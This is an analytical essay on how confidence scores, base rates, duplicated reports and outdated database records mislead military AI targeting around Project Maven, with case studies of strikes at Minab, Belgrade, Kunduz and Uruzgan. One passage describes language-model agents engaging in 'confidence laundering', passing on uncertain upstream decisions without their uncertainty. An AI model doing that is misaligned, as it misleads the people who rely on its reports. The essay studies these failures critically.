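The detector is the same in every row. To make 90 percent of its alerts correct when one object in 100 is a launcher, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

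Military planners in effect use the bottom row of this table when they argue for accepting more algorithmic errors at sea. In the interview with Bateman, Manson says people have told her that once civilian ships have had time to leave a declared zone, nearly everything still there is hostile, so an algorithm can be good enough if it detects that something is there. This reasoning holds as long as only hostile ships remain. It fails for a fishing boat whose crew never heard the warning, and Manson adds that a force would have to be very careful about its own vessels.

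The base rate also affects individual scores. If engineers train and calibrate a model on images in which half the vehicles are launchers, that one-in-two rate is built into its scores, and the odds need rescaling for use in the field. On those images, a score of 0.82 means odds of about 4.6 to 1 in favour of a launcher. If only one vehicle in 100 in the area is a launcher, dividing those odds by 99 gives about 0.046 to 1, or a probability of 4.4 percent. This correction assumes that launchers and other vehicles look the same in the field as in training and only their proportions differ. It also needs an estimate of the local base rate. A unit may not have one, but a rough estimate is better than keeping the one-in-two rate from training.

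Specialists can make the same mistake in prose. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), a paper on certifying Navy weapons, describes an algorithm that identifies objects correctly 90 percent of the time and has to tell a church steeple and a hospital tower from a missile launcher. Two paragraphs later, the paper gives a "10% likelihood" that the algorithm would identify a hospital or church as the target. The two figures need not match, because a commander cannot tell from overall accuracy which errors a system makes. An algorithm that classifies 100 steeples, 100 hospital towers and 100 launchers with 90 percent accuracy makes 30 errors. If all 30 are launchers that it mistakes for towers, it never flags a church or hospital. If all 30 are steeples and towers that it mistakes for launchers, it produces 130 alerts, and 23 percent of them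 point at a church or hospital.

### What a threshold removes

At some point, software has to turn a score into a yes or a no. Suppose a tool marks every object that scores above 0.50 as "hostile", and 20 objects pass, ten with scores of 0.51 and ten with scores of 0.99. If the scores are well calibrated, about five of the first ten are hostile and nearly all of the second ten are. About 15 of the 20 labels are therefore right, but the tool passes on only the labels, so the receiver can't tell which ten deserve another look.

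A higher threshold would remove the doubtful entries, but it would also discard the five or so hostile objects among them. Where to put the line depends on the cost of each kind of error, which is a commander's judgment more than an engineer's. Passing the score along with the label would let different users draw different lines: a staff officer deciding where to send a drone might want everything above 0.30, and one drawing up a strike list almost nothing below 0.99. (Whether people check less when they see a high number is a separate matter.)

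Maven's first users could see the effect of the confidence threshold. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviews Manson about the early trials in Somalia, where the algorithms judged each video frame separately and detections flickered on and off. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. If the threshold is 0.50, a truck that scores 0.48, 0.53 and 0.49 in successive frames will flicker this way. Averaging over frames is a sensible way to reduce the flicker, but the steadier box then looks as reliable as one around a truck that scored 0.99 throughout. Averaging 30 frames of the same truck from the same angle also doesn't provide 30 independent pieces of evidence.

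### Three steps of 90 percent

Suppose three steps have to go right for a claim to be true. A model identifies a vehicle as a launcher, a fusion program matches it to the correct track, and a database lookup assigns it to an enemy unit. If each step is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The screen may show only the 90 percent from the last step, because the program that ran that step wrote to the screen.

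Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the share of cases that are entirely right could be anywhere from 70 percent, if the three kinds of error never coincide, to 90 percent, if they always do. The displayed figure is therefore the best case, and it requires every early mistake to occur in a case that the last step would have got wrong anyway.

The last program's 90 percent may be accurate under the conditions in which it was tested. Testers usually give a component correct inputs, so the figure means that the component is right 90 percent of the time when everything before it was right. That condition tends to be lost when the figure is passed on. Language-model agents can produce a similar failure, called confidence laundering, in which an uncertain upstream decision is passed on as an output that doesn't show the uncertainty, and the next part relies on it too heavily.

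One remedy is for each program to multiply the probability it receives by its own reliability, so that the figure it passes on covers the whole claim. This requires a tested reliability figure for every step, including those done by people. Without such figures, the display can at least show which part of the claim the percentage covers, as in "unit match 90%, vehicle type not rechecked".

### One report that arrives three times

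Combining evidence should raise confidence, and there is a simple rule for how much. The likelihood ratio of a report is the chance of receiving it if the claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

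Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a village contains a launcher, which means odds of 1 to 9. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31 percent. Suppose the same report arrives three times, as the original message, in an allied bulletin that repeats it, and in a software summary of the day's traffic. If the fusion program treats these as three independent reports, it multiplies the odds by 4 three times, gets 64 to 9, and displays 88 percent.

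The addition rule is valid only if the reports are independent given whether the claim is true or false. In the general form, the second term uses the likelihood ratio of report 2 given that report 1 has already arrived. A copy of report 1 will arrive whether or not there is a launcher in the village, so its ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the total stays at 31 percent. Reports that partly overlap add more than a copy but less than independent reports. When two analysts study the same photograph separately, the second report adds some evidence because one analyst may notice what the other missed, but neither can correct for a photograph of the wrong village.

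The best remedy is to trace each report to its origin before combining it with others. If all three messages carry the identifier of the original observation as provenance, software can count that observation once. Paraphrase makes tracing hard, because an allied bulletin may deliberately hide its source and a summary may omit it. Adding sensors does not necessarily solve the problem. Jatho and Kroll consider it an open question whether systems that combine many sensor types are harder to deceive. A second sensor complicates the deceiver's job, but extra inputs also create more ways to attack the system.

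When nobody can trace the overlap, engineers can combine position estimates with covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. Let a and b be two estimates of an object's position, and let A and B be their covariance matrices, which describe the expected errors in each direction. The combined estimate x, with covariance P, is:

P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

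x = P[ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

The software chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that minimizes some measure of P, such as its determinant. The ordinary formula for independent estimates, P⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹, gives both full weight, whereas covariance intersection gives them weights that add up to 1. If neither input understates its error, the result does not either, however much the two inputs overlap.

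This safety costs precision, and the cost is largest when the estimates were independent after all.

| Two radars | Error if treated as independent | Error with covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an error of 100 m in every direction | 71 m | 100 m |
| One has 100 m east–west and 400 m north–south, the other the reverse | 97 m in each direction | 137 m in each direction |

In the first row, the second radar adds nothing. In the second row it still helps a great deal, because each radar is good where the other is poor. The method can't correct for an input whose stated error is wrong, such as a radar that reports an error of 100 metres while facing the wrong way.

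Labels allow a similar precaution, in which software averages the log-odds of several reports instead of adding up their evidence. Three copies of one report that each imply 31 percent then still give 31 percent. But three independent reports would also give 31 percent, when their evidence justified 88. A commander who sees 31 percent and waits for more certainty may let a real launcher escape. That risk is a good reason to trace sources and to keep the cautious formulas for cases where tracing fails.

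### From numbers to words

Most of these confidence figures reach a commander as words. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US intelligence community's standard for analytic writing, assigns probability ranges to seven expressions, each with an approved synonym.

| Expression in ICD 203 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
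| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, if only one object in 100 is a launcher, an alert from the detector that finds 90 percent of launchers is "very unlikely" to be a launcher. Counting the report three times raises the village's rating from "unlikely" to "very likely" without any new evidence.

ICD 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a bridge has a 50 percent chance of being mined. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids writers to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

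AI developers use "confidence" for the model's score, which is closer to what the directive calls likelihood. If a map labels every score above 0.80 "high confidence", an intelligence officer may reasonably read the label as a judgment that the evidence is solid, though nobody has made that judgment. The score came from one image, and the model cannot assess how good its training data were for that valley in that season.

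NATO's grading system rates the reliability of the source from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6, so a doubtful story from a usually reliable source gets B4. F and 6 mean that the grader cannot judge reliability or credibility, respectively. Software that converts the grades to a scale of quality could easily treat F as the worst grade instead of correctly treating it as a missing value. A 1 means that other sources confirm the information, so a report can earn the top credibility grade if the grader mistakes a copy of it for independent confirmation.

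People don't always assign the two grades independently. In a 1968 study for the US Army, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that graders mostly gave matching pairs such as B2 or C3. If the number usually follows from the letter, it adds little information, and a program that treats the two as separate evidence will count the source's reputation twice.

People also read different odds into the same phrase. In 1951 a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In a later experiment, 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the expression of probability. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely on most of the others, according to Richards Heuer's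 *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers interpret its terms as intended. Wintle, Fraser, Wills and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, gave 924 people online statements containing the ICD 203 terms and asked what numbers they took the terms to mean. Without guidance, 32 percent of the interpretations matched the standard, compared with 66 percent when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A link to the full table or a note that appeared under the mouse pointer made little difference. The participants were not intelligence staff, who get training in the terms, but the result is a warning against putting a label's meaning one click away. For this item, the number belongs on the first screen, where it takes up only a few characters.

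Putting a probability into words also discards information the writer had. Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded hundreds of thousands of geopolitical forecasts to the seven ICD 203 categories. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. A threshold discards information in the same way, but leaves two categories instead of seven.

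### Maven's published accuracy figures

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy are from 2024, and their meaning has already changed in the retelling. *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* reports that in tests Maven identified "objects" about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, but the original Bloomberg report was about identifying a tank. Sputnik International's *Project Maven* (2024), an article from a Russian state outlet that has reason to dwell on Maven's faults, quotes Bloomberg's wording and adds that Maven's figure could drop to 30 percent "on a snowy day".

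The comparison leaves out false alarms, whether it covers tanks or objects in general. If the figures mean that analysts found 84 percent of the tanks and the system found 60 percent, then analysts missed fewer tanks. But the figures don't show how often each mistook a barn or a bus for a tank, so they don't establish whose alerts deserve more trust.

Newer figures come mainly from Manson's book, published in 2026. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. That figure is a share of alerts, so it can't be plotted on the same trend line as the 60 percent. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres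 would produce 1,000 false detections. Even if the area held 20 launchers and Maven found them all, only about 2 percent of its detections would be right.

A system can also label an object correctly but give the wrong location for it. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, citing Manson, reports that Maven's images in Ukraine were off by as much as 50 metres. A confidence score for the label "launcher" does not cover location error, which needs its own figure beside the coordinates.

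All these numbers describe older models, some many years older, and none measures calibration. Officials have said more about speed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced Maven's vision models, told a 2025 conference that one unit's targeting work had gone from hours to minutes in an exercise. The speaker in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* judged the year by how quickly the models ran, and said latency had improved by 80 percent. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for the models. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, more carefully says that algorithms can recognise objects at a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

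The NGA could record better figures on its standard model card, a document that states what a model is for and how it performed in tests. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes the card and the agency's formal evaluation criteria. The agency had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. If a card listed false alarms and calibration by terrain and weather, a unit in the Philippines could see at once that the desert figures did not apply.

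Because such figures are not public, outsiders cannot confirm that Maven has made strikes more accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation with the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that it has. A rise in civilian deaths would not by itself prove that Maven has made strikes less accurate, since more strikes can kill more civilians even if each is as accurate as before.

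Shabibi also reconstructs a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On Shabibi's account, the detection was correct, but the commander could not have learned who was in the vehicle from even a perfectly calibrated score for "vehicle".

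## From intelligence database to target list: old records that pass as current

The vehicle that Maven detected near al-Baghdadi's compound went from detection to attack within a single raid. Buildings usually take longer. An analyst identifies a site as military and records it, and a war planner may use that record ten years later. A building's coordinates stay accurate for decades, even though its use can change over one summer.

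### How a stored record becomes a target

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of places that US forces might attack. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, each place has a "basic encyclopedia" number and one agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. The entry includes a code for the type of place, such as a naval base or an arms depot. Anyone who later searches for naval bases finds the code first and has to look for the photographs and reasoning behind it.

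When a war looks likely, planners draw candidate targets from the database, and targeting officers work out precise coordinates for each building. Military lawyers review each target, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it for a strike list. Planners can generate these lists with AI tools in Maven and sort them by distance or probability of destruction, a former senior defence official says in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The official adds that specialists designate a building years in advance, under several layers of oversight, but that the entry might then go unreviewed until planners consider a strike. The first serious check in years can therefore come in the week when analysts have the least time for it.

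Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is meant to happen at this point. (A separate step, target validation, asks whether striking the target would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims.) Current US doctrine makes vetting optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but a commander who skips it must still verify the intelligence. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, says the doctrine requires current data and tells targeting officers to review all the available intelligence instead of accepting an inherited code. But vetted and unvetted targets can look the same on a list, and a lawyer who relies on the inherited code will find nothing wrong with either.

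### MIDB, MARS and the age of a record

The DIA's database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which would automate more of the updating, but the switch is years behind schedule. The Decoder notes that the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, was already pointing to long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

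Much of what is public about the two systems comes from a June 2026 Bloomberg story by Katrina Manson, whose book supplied several of the accuracy figures for Maven. A Russian site translated the story as *Обо всем знали* (2026) and credited it to The Wall Street Journal, although the text names Bloomberg. The Decoder summarises the version in the Los Angeles Times. Because all of these articles repeat Manson's story, they count as one source.

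Manson reports that at least two databases where analysts record comments on imagery have never been linked to the authoritative one. A former senior intelligence official told her that in the mid-2010s some target data for low-priority areas such as Syria was 10 to 20 years out of date. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017 the intelligence agencies began updating their records on several thousand targets in North Korea, and the critical information alone took them more than a year. According to the Post, US forces hit 5,500 targets in the first 12 days of the war with Iran.

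Old records are less reliable where sites change use quickly. If a share c of sites changes use each year, the share of records still correct after t years is (1 − c)^t. This table uses invented yearly rates to show why age matters.

| Age of the records | Wrong per 1,000 if 1% of sites change each year | Wrong per 1,000 if 3% change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 30 |
| 5 years | 49 | 141 |
| 10 years | 96 | 263 |

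A planner who can see how old each record is will have analysts check the ten-year-old ones first. If the ages are lost between the database and the target list, all the records look equally reliable.

Showing a date without saying what it refers to is not enough either, because a record can have separate dates for its last photograph, last edit and last review. A planner can judge how old the evidence is only from the date of the photograph. Correcting the spelling of a street name resets the edit date, and a reviewer who glances at the same old photograph resets the review date. Copying an entry from MIDB into MARS could add a fourth date, later than the other three.

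### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200, most of them children. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), an unnamed US official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and the full inquiry remains unpublished.

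Nearly everything known about the chain of events comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters. Some of them may have talked to several outlets, so two newspapers that agree may be relying on the same person.

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Post dates the dividing wall to 2015. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes what anyone could have found online about the school.

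In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that a school now stood on a site coded as a naval base. Manson's sources say the analyst was looking through possible future targets and entered a note in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, and the note never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one other person. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), relaying CNN, mentions a separate surveillance tool that picked up changes at the site. These three accounts may well describe the same event. To correct the record, somebody would have had to read the note in one system and retype it in another, and it is unclear whose job that was. A person familiar with the process told the Post that responsibility for the entry probably lay with either the DIA or the intelligence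 staff of CENTCOM, which ran the war.

According to Manson, staff reviewed the site repeatedly over the following years without changing the database. Citing The New York Times, she writes that targeting staff were using images nobody had updated for seven years. The dates don't quite fit the usual explanation that old images caused the error. If the seven years are counted back from the strike, the images came from about 2019, but Bloomberg's later investigation found a football pitch and playground markings in a satellite picture from 2018. A seven-year-old image should therefore have shown a school. Either the reviewers had older pictures than reported, or they checked the compound without looking closely at this building.

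People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the DIA's "target coding" still labelled the building as military when the agency sent it to CENTCOM, and that officers there used it to create the strike coordinates. Accounts of the label differ. One of the Post's sources said the building had been listed as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot target in the same area.

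CNN reported in July, citing three sources, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN follow-up, that two of the sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, says that both MIDB and MARS marked the Iranian data as needing an update before use.

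The retellings disagree about what form these warnings took. Cohen writes of warnings in databases, while The New Arab describes alerts built into the platform for developing targets. Common Dreams reports that senior officials "received messages" that the intelligence needed new vetting. The difference matters because a junior officer could click away a banner without an admiral ever seeing the warning.

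Xinhua's summary also explains how the school's record missed the last round of updates. Senior Pentagon officials were pressing for targets, so analysts started with the "high-level" ones: missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that directly threatened US forces. Starting there was reasonable, but it was a mistake to leave the "low-level" targets on the list when time ran out. A naval base would still be there a week later, so CENTCOM could have held back all fixed targets whose records nobody had updated.

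Several later checks might have caught the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that human reviewers normally look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, The Decoder reports, but it remains unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again.

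The Pentagon had reportedly cut its teams that specialise in protecting civilians by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's own team from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. These claims come from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, as relayed by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter. According to TribLive, CENTCOM's spokesman denied the figure of one person but gave no other. A former official quoted there said the no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack, were known to be out of date and that work on updating them had stopped.

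US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Palantir's Maven software had cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

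Palantir's answer is reasonable as a statement about who owns the data, since the DIA maintains the records. But the staff thought the software was checking the intelligence, while Palantir thought the military was. If both reports are right, each side left the check to the other, and nothing on the screen alerted either to this.

### Human error, a bad database or too much trust in AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and that it probably reflected a common human error. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make it, because a deeper look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have turned up the school. He is probably right about the search. But a person had already found the school in 2019 without AI, and the finding was not passed on because it was recorded in an unlinked tool. The same would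 have happened to an AI model's finding if the model had written it into that tool.

Albergotti also writes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the site. That was a fair inference in March, but it fits badly with the age warnings CNN reported four months later. If senior officers did bypass those warnings, "human error" is accurate but mild, since they would have knowingly used old data. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also says targeting declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, so much that he could barely find people for it in 2017.

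Faults in the database explain how one part of the intelligence system could hold a correct observation for seven years while another part held the opposite, but they don't explain what happened at the end. By CNN's account, both databases marked the data as too old to use, so information about its age did reach the target-development stage, at least in a general form.

The warning may have failed partly because it was so general. When a warning covers much of a target list, commanders know that some of the targets are wrong but not which ones, and they can obey it only by holding back every target it covers. Commanders in a hurry can override such a warning much more easily than a note saying that one particular building is now a school. The analyst had written that note, but the people who needed it were working in another system.

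Erfan's article and a French article on the same investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, both list over-reliance on AI as one contributing cause of the strike, alongside faulty intelligence and outdated images. Their headlines give AI a larger role. Erfan's says the Pentagon blames AI, and the French one attributes the strike to Palantir's software. The false code also predated the software's role in this war. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site had very likely been on a US target list already.

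Maven may still have made the strike more likely, even though it did not invent the target. A force that can process 1,000 targets in a day will reach its old, low-priority records on the first day of a war, before anyone has updated them. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. Lawfare similarly argues that AI spreads the results of bad data with unprecedented speed and scale. One objection is that speed alone does not force anyone to strike an unchecked target. Commanders chose the pace and could have used the time Maven saved to check more.

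Just Security argues more specifically that if Maven took in old DIA codes without a layer of verification, it may have "laundered" the error into the strike package "with a false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible because a ten-year-old record looks like a fresh assessment when it comes out of the software with precise coordinates and a priority rank. But nobody has published what the Minab entry looked like on a Maven screen. The argument is strong if the screen showed a rank without a date, but much weaker if it clearly showed the date of the last image.

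The public evidence best supports an account that combines an unlinked database with a decision to go ahead despite its warnings. How much weight to give over-reliance on Maven depends on that missing screen and on how many staff expected the software to catch old data.

### What the changes to Maven can and cannot fix

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of further Bloomberg reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. The military has added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened the procedure for updating planned targets before a strike. Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how the company now emphasizes civilian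 protection when presenting itself to a divided Washington.

Erfan treats the new functions as proof that Palantir fixed the gap it had denied responsibility for. The functions suggest that the check was technically possible and that Maven either lacked it or did it less well in February, but they don't show whether anyone had asked for it before.

The checks should help. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are wrong, and the software finds them as reliably as the detector in the earlier example found launchers. Analysts again get 585 flags, most of them false alarms. Among the 9,415 records without a flag, ten are still wrong, or about one in 940 instead of one in 100. That is a large improvement if somebody works through all 585 flags. But in the last days before a war, with senior officials pressing for targets, the flags could become 585 more warnings that people bypass. The ten remaining errors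 would also have passed an AI check, which could make people trust them more.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want targets checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have flagged the school at Minab. It would work less well where few people put anything online, and an enemy who learned of it could register a barracks as a school. A mismatch should therefore prompt a person to review the target rather than cause its automatic deletion.

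More fundamentally, Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If the software flags a building as a clinic and a planner takes it off the day's list, the building still keeps its military code unless someone also changes the DIA's record. The next planner who uses the database without seeing the flag then starts from the old error. The analyst's note had the same limitation in 2019.

Keeping AI from overwriting the record is reasonable, because a model that could correct an entry could just as easily recode a real clinic as a barracks, and the change would spread to everyone who relies on the database. It would be safer to let Maven attach a dispute to the official entry and show that dispute to every user until a named analyst resolves it. Manson reports that an unpublished Pentagon targeting document, revised in April, calls for the whole joint targeting system to exchange standardised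 intelligence and stop relying on local databases. It also says that no single solution has emerged.

### Belgrade, 1999: a doubt that stopped nothing

The US military had struck the wrong building based on old data long before Maven. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

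George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July. Officers had the arms agency's street address but no map that marked its building. They estimated its position from house numbers on parallel streets, a technique adapted from land navigation that was far too imprecise for aiming bombs. They chose a building roughly 300 metres from the right one.

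The military then checked the target against its databases and found no problem. The embassy had moved to its new site in 1996, but none of the databases used for validation had the new address, so checking several of them did not help. Military planners also assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. Tenet told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and that it had suffered as the workforce was spread thin.

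According to the official accounts, one intelligence officer suspected that the arms agency was in a different building, though he did not know that the targeted building was an embassy. He raised the question by telephone with working-level colleagues, including staff at the task force in Naples, and tried again when he learned that the strike was about to go ahead. Nobody with the power to stop the strike heard a clear objection. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

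The doubt about the Minab target had been on file for seven years, and people were discussing the doubt about the Belgrade target by telephone in the days before the attack. Raising the doubt did not put the target on hold in either case. In both cases, it would have helped to have a rule that any analyst's written doubt suspends a fixed target until someone answers it. Such a rule would also cause needless delays, but delaying a strike on an office building or a naval base usually does little harm.

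### Kunduz, 2015: a correct list that stayed on the ground

Even an accurate record is useless if the people about to fire don't have it. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US no-strike list, and MSF had sent its coordinates to the military again days earlier.

CENTCOM published its investigation, with redactions, in April 2016. The crew had taken off early to support troops they believed were in combat, without the normal briefing or the no-strike list. In flight the aircraft's electronic communications failed, so headquarters could not send the missing material or receive the aircraft's video. The intended target was an Afghan intelligence service building that the Taliban had seized. But the crew had moved further out after what they took to be a missile attack,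 and from there the correct coordinates pointed their sensors at an open field. They searched for the nearest large building matching the description they had received and chose the hospital, about 400 metres from the real target. When they returned to their original orbit, the same coordinates led to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the building's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched those of the hospital on it.

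Software could have made that comparison almost instantly, so Kunduz is one of the better arguments for automating part of this work. The same software would have approved the strike on the embassy in Belgrade, because its list would have had the embassy's old address. MSF telephoned an American officer at Bagram about 12 minutes after the Kunduz attack began. By the military's own account, headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, by which time the gunship had stopped firing.

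## Relays and summaries: how doubts and caveats drop out

Many warnings reach a commander through other people, who shorten and reword them. Language models now do some of this work and can lose the same kinds of detail. Human relays are easier to study because, in one case, the US military published most of the messages.

### Uruzgan, 2010: how "children" became "possible children"

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The passengers were civilians, but a US special forces team a few miles away had mistaken them for a Taliban force coming to attack it. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), lists up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while Type Investigations (2013) lists up to 27 dead. Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation. His redacted file became public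 in 2011, and the ACLU's *Targeted Killing FOIA Database* lists it in 28 parts.

A Predator drone filmed the convoy and sent the video to Florida, where image analysts called screeners were watching. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one analyst watched the screen while another typed conclusions, which the screeners sent by chat to a mission intelligence coordinator in Nevada. The coordinator read the messages aloud to the drone's pilot and camera operator. The pilot radioed an air controller with the special forces team, and the controller told the ground force commander, who had to decide whether to attack the convoy but could not see it.

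In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory uses McHale's file to set the chat messages beside the radio calls.

| Local time | Screeners' chat | Pilot's radio call |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A possible weapon on a man in the back of the pick-up | A possible weapon, "possible rifle" |
| 05:36–05:37 | At least one child near the SUV, helping the men load it | None reported; the crew disputed the message among themselves |
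| 05:38 | Two children at the SUV | A possible rifle and "two possible children" |
| 05:40–05:41 | A man helped a child into the back of the SUV | "Potential use of human shields" |

The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screener hadn't said "possible child", and why the screeners were so quick to report children but not a rifle. He then added "possible" himself. He later told McHale that the crew used the word whenever it was unsure of a screener's identification.

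The pilot told the controller that the screeners had reported two possible children. The screeners had actually reported two children, without the "possible", and the crew had seen none. A commander who heard both reports might have asked for a second look. The word "possible" hid the disagreement and made the children sound as uncertain as a rifle that the screeners themselves had called only possible.

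The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The crew thought it saw somebody being thrown into the back of the pick-up and reported human shields without consulting the screeners. Gregory thinks it is impossible to know whether the crew was reinterpreting the message about the child.

The wording changed again about an hour before the strike. According to David Cloud's 2011 reconstruction in the Los Angeles Times, based on the cockpit transcript, the pilot reported 21 "military-aged males", no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The crew said they were more like adolescents, in their early teens, and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. General Robert Otto, who investigated for the Air Force, concluded that the crew's faulty communications had allowed adolescents "to be transformed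 into military aged males" (quoted by Type Investigations).

Other messages lost their qualifiers that morning. The commander had asked for an "AirTIC", a precautionary request for aircraft before any fighting starts. "TIC" alone means "troops in contact", that is, soldiers already exchanging fire. "AirTIC" was not an official term, and the aviation duty officer's log recorded only a TIC. The helicopter crews rushed to take off, and one crew then radioed that 35 to 50 Taliban were manoeuvring on US positions. Shortly before, the vehicles had been about four miles from the nearest of those positions, and their passengers had stopped to pray.

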